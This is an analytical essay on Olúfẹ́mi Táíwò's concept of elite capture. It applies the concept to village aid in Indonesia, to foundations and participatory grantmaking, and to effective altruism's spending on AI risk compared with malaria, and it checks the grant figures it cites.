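# Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò's idea of elite capture, applied to philanthropy, effective altruism and the AI agenda

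## What elite capture means and how it works

Elite capture is the control of a group's political agenda and resources by the group's most advantaged members. Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University in Washington, took the term from research on aid to poor countries and applied it to politics in general. He set out the idea in a 2020 essay and enlarged it in a 2022 book, *Elite Capture: How the Powerful Took Over Identity Politics (And Everything Else)*. (Another philosopher of the same name, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò of Cornell University, wrote *Against Decolonisation* and is a different person.)

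Most of Táíwò's examples come from activism and universities, but in 2022 he and Joshua Stein wrote a Guardian article on effective altruism (EA). Members of this movement use evidence and calculation to find where money or work does the most good. Some are also longtermists, who think improving the far future is a key moral priority and often conclude that this favours work to reduce the risk of human extinction.

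### From village aid to political agendas

In development economics, the term refers narrowly to local elites taking too much of the aid meant for the poor. For example, a government sends money or rice to a village for its poor, the village head and other notables help distribute it, and too much goes to them and their relatives. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) point out that local leaders often know better than a distant ministry who is poor, but governments often don't use this knowledge because they expect the leaders to cheat.

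They set out to measure how much harm the cheating does. In 2011 Indonesia was expanding PKH, a programme that pays poor families if they meet certain school and health requirements. In 400 villages the researchers randomly varied who chose the recipients. Half the villages kept the usual method, in which officials estimate a household's poverty from what it owns and who lives in it. In the other half, a local meeting ranked households by poverty, and officials did not check the result. Some of these meetings were open to everyone and drew 59 percent of households on average. For the others, the hamlet head invited only five to eight local leaders.

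They measured capture with a regression coefficient. They used a household's consumption per person (in logarithms) and whether it counted as elite to predict whether it received a benefit. A household counted as elite if at least two survey respondents named it as a leader's household or as related to one. The coefficient on "elite" is the extra chance of a benefit that an elite household has over an equally poor household without those connections.

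In the experiment, that coefficient was slightly below zero under every method, even where the leaders did the ranking by themselves. Alatas and colleagues suggest one reason is that only about 12 percent of households received PKH, and a village head can more easily pass for middle-income than for very poor. Their survey data on three older programmes did show capture. Holders of formal office and their relatives were almost 5 percentage points more likely than equally poor neighbours to receive a cash benefit, 3 points more likely to get subsidised rice and 8 points more likely to get free health insurance. Informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 to 7 points less likely to receive benefits. An earlier version of *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) found capture when benefits were handed out but none when the lists were drawn up.

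Elite capture reduced welfare very little. Elite households were about 15 percent of the population, were at most 8 percentage points more likely to get a benefit that 42 percent of households got, and were 9 percent richer than everyone else. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.08/0.42 by 0.09 gives about 0.003, so capture made the average recipient roughly 0.3 percent better off than without it. In a fuller calculation that gives more weight to money in the hands of the poor, ending capture by office-holders would have gained about half a percentage point of the welfare that the programmes could achieve. Measuring poverty more accurately would have gained more than 20 times as much.

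The last of the three factors is the smallest. The leaders were barely richer than their neighbours, so society lost little when money went to them. Where the gap between the advantaged and the rest is wider, society loses more from the same favouritism. The village heads also had no say over what the programmes were for. Charitable foundations have that kind of power when they decide which problems to fund, and it is the kind that interests Táíwò most.

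Táíwò gave an example to Kelly Hayes, host of the podcast Movement Memos. It came from Barbara Smith, who helped found the Combahee River Collective, the Black feminist group that coined the term "identity politics" in the 1970s. Smith suggested that American gay organisations put so much into winning marriage because their better-placed members, such as white gay men, had more to gain from it than from harder issues that would have meant challenging more of society. In this account, the advantaged members had first say over the agenda, though no money went missing.

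### Who gets into the room

*Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) starts with a phone call between Táíwò and Helen, a freelance journalist. Helen had given up a story because, she said, she had "no idea what it's like to be Black", and she offered him her notes. Táíwò thought the offer was kind but also a trap. He is Black, but he was also a tenure-track professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood Helen was imagining. If he had, he writes, the call would probably never have happened.

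Helen was acting on a popular version of standpoint epistemology. Standpoint epistemology holds that knowledge depends on social position, that marginalized people have some advantages in gaining it, and that research should reflect this. Táíwò accepts these claims. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who argues that they follow from ordinary empiricism plus a modest account of how society affects what people look for and find. Táíwò objects to a habit that has grown up around them, which he came to call deference politics. People practice it when they hand attention or authority to whoever is present from a marginalized group instead of changing who is present.

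Táíwò traces the problem to "rooms", his word for any settings where people make consequential decisions, such as newsrooms, boards and conferences. Being in a room is an advantage, and people often get in because of advantages they already have. The people most harmed by an injustice are more likely than others to be in prison, short of work or without internet access, as 44 percent of humanity was when he wrote. So they are mostly absent when others discuss their problems.

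The members of a marginalized group who gain access are therefore unusual in ways that bear on the subject under discussion. Táíwò uses his own family as an example. For most of the 20th century, American immigration quotas favoured Europeans. The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965 opened immigration to others, with a preference for skilled workers, and his parents qualified. He was born into the resulting advantages, was placed in selective classes at high school, and went on to university. Táíwò notes that about 112,000 Nigerian-Americans hold advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. That is more than 700 people in deep poverty for each degree-holder, and an American editor who wants a Nigerian view will almost certainly get it from a degree-holder. The figures suggest how severe the selection is, but they don't show how far the two groups disagree.

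Deference is the last step in this process. When people in the room defer to whichever member of the group is present, they pass on the distortion already created by how people were selected to be there, and they make it look as if the whole group had consented.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, 100 of them advantaged. Each advantaged member has a 20 percent chance of entering the room, and each of the other 900 has a 1 percent chance. On average, 20 advantaged members and 9 others get in, so a tenth of the group supplies about 69 percent of its members in the room. Suppose also that the 100 care most about fair promotion at work and the 900 about cheaper housing. An outsider who defers to one of the 29 at random will hear about promotion roughly two times in three, even if every speaker is sincere. More courteous behavior inside the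 room won't change that, but raising the others' chance of entry from 1 to 3 percent would, because an average of 27 of them would then get in alongside the same 20.

The argument depends on advantaged people and everyone else wanting different things. Where they agree, an unrepresentative group does little harm. Táíwò draws some of his evidence for disagreement from his own career. He told Matene Toure, in an interview for the magazine Public Seminar, that if someone had asked him a few years earlier for the pressing issues in the study of racism, he would have been readier to talk about the content of his graduate courses than about prisons, immigration law or the International Monetary Fund. The reading lists made him angry because he encountered them in class, and the university made them easy to discuss. This is a single case recalled from memory, though it is somewhat more credible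 because it is unflattering to him.

Táíwò accepts deference in some cases but opposes it as a default. He told Toure that people should simply have believed those who said that waterboarding was torture, and in the essay he grants that the person who receives deference may well know more than anyone else in the room. He objects to default deference because it lets people avoid responsibility for their decisions and because it substitutes testimony for a plan. As he explained to Hayes, even a representative account of what oppression is like would not tell anyone how to end it.

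### What the book adds

In the book, Táíwò treats elite capture as a tendency of nearly all social life, though a reader of the essay could take it for a fault of well-meaning activists. In the first chapter (previewed on Perlego as *What Is Elite Capture?*), he writes that critics who call identity politics a preoccupation of rich white people or professionals are partly right, but that the same is true of everything else. He uses "elite" to describe a relation between groups, following the political scientist Jo Freeman, who defines an elite as a small group with power over a larger group to which it belongs, usually without having to answer to it. So the same professor can be elite among Black Americans and have no influence at a faculty meeting.

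Nobody has to plan elite capture. In *Is It Worth It?* (2022), an exchange with the reviewer John-Baptiste Oduor, Táíwò quotes his own first chapter, which describes elite capture as "not a conspiracy" but "a kind of system behavior". He retells the fable of the emperor's new clothes to show how people can sustain an arrangement that they see through. As Bellum explains in the review *Elite Capture* (2022), Táíwò reads the townspeople as cheering the naked emperor because bad things can happen to those who don't, whatever they privately think of his outfit.

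Elite capture also builds on itself. Táíwò told Hayes that advantaged people have more time for politics and fewer landlords and police officers to contend with, so they win more often, and those who win office write rules for everyone else. More subtly, elite capture affects how a group understands its own problems. Táíwò remarked to Toure that racism is a simpler matter for a salaried professor than for a man doing forced labour in Angola Prison in Louisiana. An institution that mostly responds to professors will gradually come to favour the simpler account.

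Elite capture comes in degrees, like inequality of wealth. Even if every society is unequal, one in which the top 1 percent own a tenth of everything is less unequal than one in which they own half. Táíwò thinks control over an agenda varies in the same way. He calls this a practical kind of inequality, an inequality in what people get to do.

Táíwò takes his historical case from *Black Bourgeoisie*, a 1957 study of the American Black middle class by the sociologist E. Franklin Frazier. Frazier wrote that Black newspapers celebrated when a Black doctor became president of a local affiliate of the American Medical Association. The doctor had opposed a national health programme, and the association opposed "socialized medicine". The appointment raised the standing of Black professionals, but it also put another opponent of public health care in office, against the interests of Black patients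 who could not pay a doctor.

Frazier found the same pattern in the campaign for a separate Black economy. When Booker T. Washington's National Negro Business League first met in 1900, its 115 delegates were together worth less than $1 million, so the plan had almost no capital behind it. It still survived for decades. Frazier thought this was because it suited business owners who hoped for captive customers and professionals who hoped for jobs in white marketing firms. He also claimed that the Black middle class exploited poorer Black people as ruthlessly as whites did, which even Táíwò considers an overstatement.

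### Constructive politics in Flint

Táíwò's remedy is to change the filter that does the damage. He calls this constructive politics, which means building institutions that give absent people power over outcomes, such as tenants' unions and movement newspapers. In the essay, he says the gravest danger to social justice is elites, above all tech corporations, taking over the means by which people produce and share knowledge. His main example of resistance comes from the water crisis in Flint, Michigan.

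In April 2014, under an emergency manager named Darnell Earley, the city of Flint began taking its water from the Flint River. Within a month, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming. Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality, which had fifty trained scientists, told them it was safe. After the American Civil Liberties Union circulated a leaked federal memo about lead, the department left two contaminated samples out of a report, which kept the reported lead levels within the legal limit. Táíwò emphasises that Earley is Black, like many of the people who drank the water, but sharing an identity with the official in charge did not help them.

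The residents recruited scientists with laboratories, gave their neighbours sampling kits, and showed that the official report was fraudulent. In Táíwò's terms, they had built a new room. At first this won them national attention, platitudes and some mockery, but little else. By 2020, when he was writing, further campaigning had brought the replacement of the faulty pipes to its final stage, and Michigan was agreeing to a $600 million settlement for affected families. Táíwò does not call this a full victory, because lawyers' fees would take a substantial part of the money and no payment could undo the harm to people who had already drunk the water.

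Flint is one case, and Táíwò chose it. The campaign also relied heavily on elites, since the residents could not have proved their complaints without scientists and laboratories. But unlike in Helen's phone call, the residents set the question. They decided that somebody had to test the water, and the scientists joined them in doing it, without anyone asking residents to describe how the crisis felt.

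### What would count against the theory

*Power to the People*, a review in Raven Magazine, accepts Táíwò's diagnosis but objects that he puts structures in place of the people who built them. Táíwò tells the life of Lilica Boal, a middle-class Cape Verdean who joined the independence movement against Portugal and ran its school in Guinea. But when he turns to the present, he writes that "history" and "the powers that be" built the rooms people now sit in. The review argues that if nobody in particular built them, readers cannot learn from the past who might be able to rebuild them. It also argues that incentives explain what people do only in combination with their beliefs. A merchant who cheers the naked emperor may not believe in the clothes, but he does believe that he would be worse off if he stayed silent.

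Táíwò's text contains a partial answer, in a passage that Raven Magazine itself quotes. He says there that people can, "to some extent at will", ignore what social structures push them to do. The magazine adds that he hardly develops the thought. He develops it a little in Táíwò and Oduor, where he says that a worker can still vote yes in a union election, whatever pressure a boss applies. Oduor had read the book in the opposite way, as blaming elite capture on individuals' bad choices. Nicholas Whittaker, reviewing the book in The Point, rejects that reading and quotes Táíwò's line that to blame the morals of elites is "to confuse effect for cause". The two positions are compatible, since structures explain why a pattern outlasts the people who hold office, while people acting together can still alter those structures.

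That answers the charge that the theory leaves no room for choice. The practical half of the Raven objection stands, because the book's vocabulary does little to help identify which people, with what powers and beliefs, changed a structure in the past. Oduor makes a related objection to the examples, arguing that a war of independence in Guinea-Bissau and a quarrel among American activists are very different situations, and that a shared metaphor is not enough to support an analogy between them. Táíwò is at his best when he is most specific, as when the essay names an act of Congress, a state agency and an emergency manager, which are details a campaigner can use.

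A harder problem is that capture may be too easy to find. The reviewer at communist.red quotes the book as calling it a relationship that "can never truly be eradicated". If so, no group is entirely free of it, and since capture comes in degrees, it makes more sense to ask what a low level looks like. The Indonesian study gives an example where a researcher looking for capture would have had to report none. Leaders' families did no better than equally poor families in the PKH experiment, and informal leaders did worse in the older programmes.

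Táíwò uses the term "elite capture" for two different things. In the essay it means control by the advantaged, while in the book it happens when they steer resources toward their own narrower ends. The leaders-only meetings fit only the first definition, because village elites had control but did not steer resources that way. Counting who is in the room is therefore not enough to establish harm.

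The capture of an agenda is harder to test than the capture of money, because a researcher first has to say what the group's agenda was before anyone captured it. Geoff Shullenberger, in the Washington Examiner's *Is wokeness just for the elite?*, doubts that identity politics began outside the elite. He argues that the Combahee River Collective consisted mainly of college-educated writers and academics, so its ideas may have moved from one part of an elite to another. Jacobin's *Did Elites Really Take Over Identity Politics?* (2022), Oduor's original review, opens with the same suspicion. Táíwò could reply that "elite" is relative and that these women had little power in either the Black or the feminist movement of their day. That reply is fair, but if anyone can count as elite in relation to someone, the analyst has to name the group and its advantaged members before looking at the results.

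A researcher could test for elite capture by asking a broad sample of the group to rank its problems, splitting the answers by advantage, and checking whose ranking the organisation's budget and campaigns follow where the two differ. If they follow the ranking of the less advantaged majority, or if the rankings don't differ, the advantaged have captured nothing that matters. If they follow the ranking of the advantaged minority, one rival explanation remains, which is that the advantaged know more about what can be won. Smith's claim about marriage would fail if poorer gay men and lesbians had ranked it as high as richer ones did. Táíwò makes no such comparison in the essay. He argues from cases and from the logic of the filter.

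## How funders come to define the problems

Táíwò extended his argument to charitable foundations in an interview with Kitana Ananda for Nonprofit Quarterly. When she asked how elite capture works in nonprofits, he replied that such organisations were part of the reason he had chosen the word "elite". The left's more usual term, "the bourgeoisie", refers to business owners, and it fits badly where someone's power comes from a grants budget, a newsroom or a military command.

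Táíwò is interested in foundations mainly because of the information they produce. In his account, they spread research on who is suffering, from what, and what would help, and other organisations act on it. A foundation has more influence when it convinces a health ministry that the country lacks clinics than when it builds one itself, because the ministry's view affects the whole health budget. Patients might have said that the country lacks nurses. Táíwò asks how far the power "to name and frame problems" could pass from funders to the people charities are supposed to serve.

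### From choosing a field to proving its importance

Táíwò doesn't spell out how this power builds up, but an invented case shows how it could. A foundation wants to help poor children in one city. Its trustees, several of whom made their money in software, choose to fund tutoring by computer. Their staff invite proposals that would measurably raise test scores within two years. A parents' association believes that children miss school because damp flats make them ill, but it needs the money, so it proposes a tutoring club and mentions the damp near the end. University researchers study tutoring because it gives them data and funding. After ten years there are forty studies of tutoring and two of damp. If new trustees ask which approach has more evidence behind it, the staff can truthfully say that tutoring does.

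Everyone in this example is honest, and the researchers may be excellent. They might find that the tutoring fails, in which case a serious foundation would stop paying for it. But nobody paid them to measure damp, so their evaluations can't show that it matters more, or that the foundation should have asked a different question.

Cohen and Bat (2025), in *Business elites and the political economy of philanthropy*, describe how something close to the last two steps happens in research on African philanthropy itself. African foundations set up and fund a think tank to promote research and teaching on the subject. A centre at the University of Cambridge studied the foundation of the Nigerian banker Tony Elumelu while working as its partner. Much of the literature presents African giving as a form of solidarity, but from 2010 to 2019, gifts of over $1 million from the five African countries with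 the highest concentration of rich people came to only about $100 million a year. Cohen and Bat suggest that such modest giving is so visible partly because most of the research draws on the foundations' own work. Researchers who are paid by funders to study funders have an unusually strong reason to write favourably about them, so funded research on other subjects, such as malaria, may well be more independent.

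### Why familiar applicants win

The parents' association knew how to rewrite its proposal, but many groups don't. Funders find it easiest to judge applicants who are legible to them, which means staff can assess them with tools they already trust, such as a record of numerical results or a recommendation from someone they know. Groups run by people who live with a problem often have less of this evidence, because their leaders did not come up through the institutions that teach people how to produce it. These groups may be just as good at the work, but funders need more time to assess them.

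When funders have a deadline, the extra time needed to check unfamiliar applicants biases them towards familiar ones. Suppose a programme officer has 1,000 hours to give away $10 million in grants of $500,000. A familiar applicant takes 50 hours to check and an unfamiliar one takes 200. Twenty familiar applicants would use all the hours and all the money. If she funds one unfamiliar group, she has time for only 16 familiar ones, and $1.5 million goes unspent. Counting each familiar grant as one unit of good, the expected total falls from 20 units to 18, even if she expects the unfamiliar group to do twice as much good with its grant. She would have to expect it to do more than four times as much good for the total to rise.

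She has no prejudice against the group, and the bias shrinks if she can carry money over to the next year or remembers that a group is quicker to check the second time. This argument is about efficiency and doesn't depend on Táíwò's theory. It would be wrong if funders who decide quickly backed unfamiliar groups as often as slower funders do, or if those groups achieved less than familiar ones with the same money.

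Jill Toh belongs to a group that helps choose grants for the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for lawsuits over digital rights. In *One year of community-led grant decision making* (Avramov, Luong and colleagues, 2026), she says the number of applications made the group ask who has the capacity, knowledge and resources to write a "good" one.

### Giving as political strategy in Africa

Unlike anyone in the tutoring story, many of the donors whom Cohen and Bat studied in West and Central Africa wanted power. The researchers held more than 80 interviews, 30 with philanthropists and the rest with people such as politicians, activists and entrepreneurs, and sorted the giving into three kinds.

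In the first kind, businessmen support governments and ruling parties. The foundation of Aliko Dangote, a Nigerian industrialist, gives mostly in places where his companies operate, and when the company announced large investments in north-eastern Nigeria, so did the foundation. Most of the businessmen interviewed said their gifts were primarily meant to strengthen ties with political patrons and the communities under them. In the second kind, donors pay for courts, anti-corruption campaigns and human rights groups, partly because the rule of law protects their businesses from governments. In the third, financiers fund start-ups and leadership schools. Elumelu's foundation says it recruits 1,000 entrepreneurs a year. This third group comes closest to defining a problem, since a donor who trains entrepreneurs to take over where politicians have failed has already decided that Africa needs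 more entrepreneurs.

Cohen and Bat do not use Táíwò's framework. Cohen (2026) does not use it in *Beyond Charity* either, but he independently reaches nearly the same conclusion, writing that elite foundations let private actors "set priorities, select beneficiaries, and define social problems". Cohen and Bat's interviews are good evidence of a business motive, because donors rarely gain by admitting that their charity is good for business. They are weaker evidence of how common that motive is, because Cohen and Bat found many of the donors through their own contacts.

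### A seat on the board

Foundations often respond to this kind of criticism by giving a board seat to someone from the community they serve. In the tutoring story, by the time a parent joined the board in the fifth year, the foundation would have chosen the field and printed the criteria, and applicants would have written their proposals to fit. She could vote for one tutoring club over another. The trustees would also have picked her, probably from parents they already knew, so Táíwò's filter would apply to her seat too. If the other trustees then deferred to her, they would be treating her approval of a shortlist as the community's approval of the programme.

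*Stop Passing the Mic* (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2025), by a consultant to nonprofits, applies Táíwò's distinction between deference and constructive politics to charities more than to the foundations that fund them. Funders' and charities' commitments to racial equity rose from $5.8 billion in 2019 to $16.5 billion in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. The consultant thinks many of the efforts that followed faltered because organizations treated racism as a matter of individual behavior. Nearly 80 percent of American nonprofit board chairs are still white.

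The consultant's cases don't fit the theory neatly. In 2023 the mostly white board of a community land trust was trying to recruit working-class members, most of them people of color. Personal invitations and knocking on doors both failed, and the new board members were so conscious of being white that they hesitated to try ideas of their own. At Restore Oakland, a nonprofit that is handing control to its members, some members ask the staff to decide for them, on the grounds that the staff are paid to think about the issues all day. The consultant concludes that deference is a limited but necessary first step, a more favorable view of it than Táíwò's. The Oakland members also have a point, because deciding takes time and formal power is of little use to people who don't have that time.

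### Letting other people choose

Participatory funding gives the people affected a share in decisions about money, which goes further than a board seat. In a well-documented trial in Austria in 2024, Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress who campaigns for wealth taxes, let 50 residents give away €25 million of her inheritance. Haselmayer and Schindler (2024), in *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung*, evaluated this "Good Council" at the council's request. Engelhorn put the money in a trust account before the council began. She ruled out unconstitutional or inhumane causes, profit-making projects and political parties, but otherwise let the members decide where the money went.

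The council's members met for six weekends, heard lectures on the distribution of wealth, and split into groups by subject. Each received €1,200 a weekend, twelve times what members of Austria's climate assembly got, and the organisers provided childcare and interpreters. This support makes it easier to take part. Of the members surveyed, 43 percent said the payment was one reason they came. According to Gulf News' *Who will receive the 25 million euros inherited by Austrian heiress*, the council chose 77 organisations, which were to get between €40,000 and €1.6 million each.

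The effect on the members is less clear. Haselmayer and Schindler surveyed them before and after and found that they had become more active in politics, but the study had no comparison group, and 11 of the 50 members did not answer the second survey. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compared members with volunteers who had not been selected and with a sample of the population. Members learned a lot about how wealth is distributed and converged on tax proposals that would exempt the first €1 million. But *The Good Council* reports no measurable effect on wider civic engagement or on people's sense that they can influence politics. It has the better study design, so the increase in political activity that Haselmayer and Schindler found probably had other causes.

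There were some signs that someone could capture a council like this, though most committees have similar problems. About a fifth of those who answered the second survey thought that some members had too much influence. One member described others offering to trade support for each other's projects. Two members pushed hard for a project that the rest of their group doubted, and the group settled on a much smaller grant.

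The council's starting point matters more. Engelhorn chose wealth as the subject, and about 40 percent of respondents would at least partly have preferred to hear other experts. Disslbacher and colleagues also found that people who volunteered already supported redistribution more than the public did. Aussiedlerbote's *Affluent Austrian supporter of taxation donates funds* reports that two of the four grants above €1 million went to groups close to Engelhorn's own cause, a left-leaning think tank and Attac Austria, which campaigns against neoliberal economics. The lectures are unlikely to be the main reason for these grants, because 97 percent of the members surveyed favoured a wealth tax before hearing any. The mix of volunteers probably mattered more, and an organiser can partly correct for that by selecting members on their opinions as well as on age and income.

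*Über Reichtum berichten* (Theine, Verita and Gartiser, 2025), a study of 162 reports in German-language media, found that journalists often concentrated on Engelhorn and neglected the council's criticism of inequality.

The Good Council spent its money once, whereas a permanent fund gives insiders more time to become established. At the Digital Freedom Fund, two outside experts used to review each application before the fund decided (Ćurčić, Domínguez de Olazábal and colleagues, 2025, *Community-led decision making*). In 2025 a group of ten people from the digital rights field, later 17, took over the decisions. In the second round they approved 13 of 73 applications, and several organisations got their first grant from the fund. The fund made the arrangement permanent in March 2026, but Avramov and colleagues note that it has yet to reconsider how it sets its strategy, criteria and priorities,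 so the group chooses the grants while the fund still defines the problems they are meant to address. The group's members are also likely to be an elite relative to the people whose rights are at stake in the lawsuits the fund supports.

Camden Giving, a London funder whose residents' panels award grants, says that Black or minority ethnic people lead 70 to 80 percent of the projects it funds. In the first three years of one of its funds, over half of the 43 grants were repeat grants to 11 organisations. The count alone doesn't show whether the panels had come to favour a small circle of groups or wanted to give good groups a steady income.

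Foundations that share power can also take it back. *Power-Sharing Under Pressure* (Nolan and Mendoza, 2026) warns that a foundation that does so regains control but loses trust. Engelhorn's trust account was a sensible precaution against such a reversal.

### The case for independent foundations

Foundations have a good reply to much of this criticism. Unlike politicians and companies, a foundation with an endowment doesn't need votes or customers, so it can pay for work that most people dislike or that won't produce results for thirty years.

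Cohen and Bat describe a case that supports the reply, although they don't offer it as a defence. Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and he and his secret police were accused of killing more than 40,000 people. When a special court in Senegal finally tried and convicted him, TrustAfrica, a foundation in Dakar, supported law students' daily monitoring of the hearings. Few politicians would have gained many votes by paying for this monitoring, and no company would have profited from it. Donors' motives in this field are often mixed. The foundation of Mohamed Ould Bouamatou, a Mauritanian banker, backed the later campaign to bring the Gambian dictator Yahya Jammeh to trial. Bouamatou had helped pay for his cousin's presidential campaign and took up the rule of law after the two fell out. The campaign against Jammeh may still have been worthwhile.

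Independence from majorities is an advantage, but it doesn't justify independence from the people a foundation means to help, who are often an unpopular minority themselves. A foundation can defy public opinion on behalf of prisoners and still ask the prisoners what they need. The defence also depends on there being many foundations with different tastes, because if a single donor provides most of the money in a field, independence protects only that donor's opinion.

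*Shifting power in today's philanthropy*, written for OpenGlobalRights by funders who had talked to 16 of their grantees, offers a narrower defence. It argues that it is a mistake to dismiss grantmakers' knowledge just because they have always made the decisions. That seems right. It also reports that the grantees valued relationships at least as much as money, which is harder to take at face value because they were talking to their funder.

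### Táíwò's advice to nonprofit workers

Táíwò shares much of the left's criticism of nonprofits. He told Ananda that someone who works a shift at Target knows the company hired them for its own benefit, while someone at Save the Children can more easily forget that the same is true of their job. But he thinks people go too far when they conclude that nothing useful can come from inside nonprofits. In his view, nonprofit workers who torment themselves over whether they are playing the saviour contribute nothing, and he advises them to "do anything besides that".

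Táíwò's main alternative is a union, which turns private complaints to a manager into joint demands backed by the threat of a strike. He also praises Bargaining for the Common Good, a strategy in which unions work out demands with community groups and press for them alongside wages and conditions. He says the Chicago Teachers Union and others have used it to win legal defence funds for immigrants and support for homeless children. The people affected take part from the start, when the coalition decides what to ask for.

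The model suits a charity's own staff better than a charity facing its funder. Teachers can strike because the school district needs them to teach. A charity that stopped work to protest a foundation's priorities would mostly hurt the people it serves, and the foundation could fund another charity.

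## Effective altruism and its donors

By 2022 much of effective altruism depended on two fortunes. One belonged to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who gave through the foundation Open Philanthropy. The other was that of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. It had lent billions of dollars of customers' money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, as Kinstler reported in *The good delusion* (2022). His FTX Future Fund, which backed longtermist projects, had put more than $130 million into the movement that year. Its staff resigned, and in 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

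The collapse prompted Táíwò and Stein to write *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* for the Guardian. They credit the movement with improving on ordinary charity, citing unconditional cash payments to poor people and work on global health, including pandemic preparation. But they argue that its culture "practically invites the most egregious forms of capture by the rich", even though judging charities by measured results should have limited what rich donors could do with them.

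Táíwò and Stein describe three ways this happens. Funders can withdraw their money from any organisation that strays too far from their wishes. The movement also recruits donors and leaders from finance and technology. Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, pitched him "earning to give", making as much money as possible in order to donate it. They grant that courting such people made strategic sense, but they think it also tied the movement's agenda to its donors' interests and outlook. Finally, the movement supplies arguments for what rich people already want to do. Longtermism lets a technology billionaire present a pet project as scientific concern for humanity. Earning to give lets Changpeng Zhao, founder of the crypto exchange Binance, keep a $33 billion fortune for now on the grounds that he will have more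 to give away later.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The threat of withdrawal would show in what grantees are afraid to say, recruitment would show in who runs the organisations, and convenient arguments would show in what donors fund. Táíwò and Stein give grant figures only for the last claim.

### What Open Philanthropy spent in 2021

According to Táíwò and Stein, Open Philanthropy gave $80 million in 2021 to the study of risks from advanced AI and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. They point out that malaria killed 627,000 people in 2020, while the effects of AI are uncertain.

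The $80 million is plausible. The largest AI grant that year was $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy also lists $9.4 million for Redwood Research, an AI alignment group, and $1.5 million for Stanford. These three grants total nearly $50 million, and Karnofsky and Berger name several other AI grantees in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* without giving a total.

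Almost half of the $80 million went to one think tank, CSET, to cover three years. CSET studies national security and new technology, which is quite different from the "far future universe of billions of digital people" that Táíwò and Stein find dubious. It is also part of Georgetown, where both of them worked. Grants of this size make the AI total vary widely from year to year, as a commenter on *Open Philanthopy’s allocation by cause area* noticed, so any single year is a poor guide to typical spending.

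The $30 million is harder to find. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to the Against Malaria Foundation includes $6.65 million for 2020 and a later grant of $22 million, but none of that size and none labelled 2021. The list may be incomplete, or Táíwò and Stein may have confused two charities. Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, announced $27 million for bednets in Nigeria and another $2 million for research on them, and the money for the nets went to Malaria Consortium.

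The comparison would mislead even with the right name, because it sets all the foundation's spending on one cause against its support for a single charity in another. Berger announced $300 million that year for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. That was three times the previous year's sum and nearly four times the AI figure. GiveWell expected to hold about $100 million of its funds over to 2022, hoping to find better uses for the money, but even $200 million would have been two and a half times what AI received. Táíwò and Stein mention that AI ranked second among the foundation's causes but don't say what came first.

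Táíwò and Stein were wrong about the balance of funding in 2021 but roughly right about where it was heading. Berger tentatively planned to give GiveWell's recommendations $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. For 2026 the foundation set aside $175 million for them, which GiveWell welcomed as an increase. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) reports that in 2025 the foundation put about 50 percent of its money into reducing global catastrophic risks, a category that includes pandemics as well as AI, and about 35 percent into global health.

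### The expected-value case

Spending more on catastrophic risks diverts money to donors' own ends only if the money would have done more good elsewhere. Táíwò and Stein don't argue that it would have. They set aside longtermism's "intellectual merits" and call the view "a powerful rhetorical device".

Effective altruists would answer by calculating expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. GiveWell calculated that the $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medication in 2021 would save more than 36,000 lives, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022). That is about $5,200 a life, so $80 million would save roughly 15,400 people, or about two in a million of the 8 billion people alive in 2022. Spending $80 million on AI would therefore save as many lives in expectation if it cut the chance of everyone dying by about two in a million.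 Longtermists also count people not yet born, so they would accept a far smaller reduction.

The weak point is that nobody can measure whether spending $80 million lowers the risk by two in a million or not at all. Ben Chugg, a mathematics graduate who drifted away from the movement, complained to Kinstler that longtermists "pull numbers out of hats" and then compare them with saving children from malaria. When MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves updated their main paper on longtermism in 2021, they cut their estimate of the future population by several orders of magnitude, which Chugg took as a sign that the estimates had always been arbitrary.

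Táíwò and Stein come close to this objection when they contrast uncertain harms from AI with known deaths from malaria. But uncertainty alone doesn't rule out spending on a risk, since people sensibly insure houses that will probably never burn down. Táíwò and Stein would have to show that the estimates of harm from AI are too weak to guide spending at all. An argument can be sound even if it suits the people who fund it, though the fact that it suits them is a good reason to check it more carefully.

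### Who persuaded whom

The dates don't support the idea that donors changed the philosophers' priorities. Nick Bostrom was already arguing for work on extinction risks in 2005, when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety ten years later, by its own account (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Bankman-Fried had not yet made his fortune when he met MacAskill. Moskovitz and Tuna's other spending also seems to show that the philosophers persuaded the donors. They have paid for campaigns to improve the lives of farm animals and for work on lead in paint and spices, which a Facebook billionaire would be unlikely to choose on his own.

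Donors can also decide whose ideas spread without changing any philosopher's mind. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, told MIT Technology Review that a few key funders, consciously or not, "select for the ideas that most resonate" with what they want. If a funder renews 80 percent of AI grants and 40 percent of poverty grants in each round, a field that starts with 100 researchers on each topic will have about 51 on AI and 6 on poverty after three rounds, even if nobody changes their mind. Technology money also reached AI research early. Effective altruism drew on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose donors include Peter Thiel's foundation and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype.

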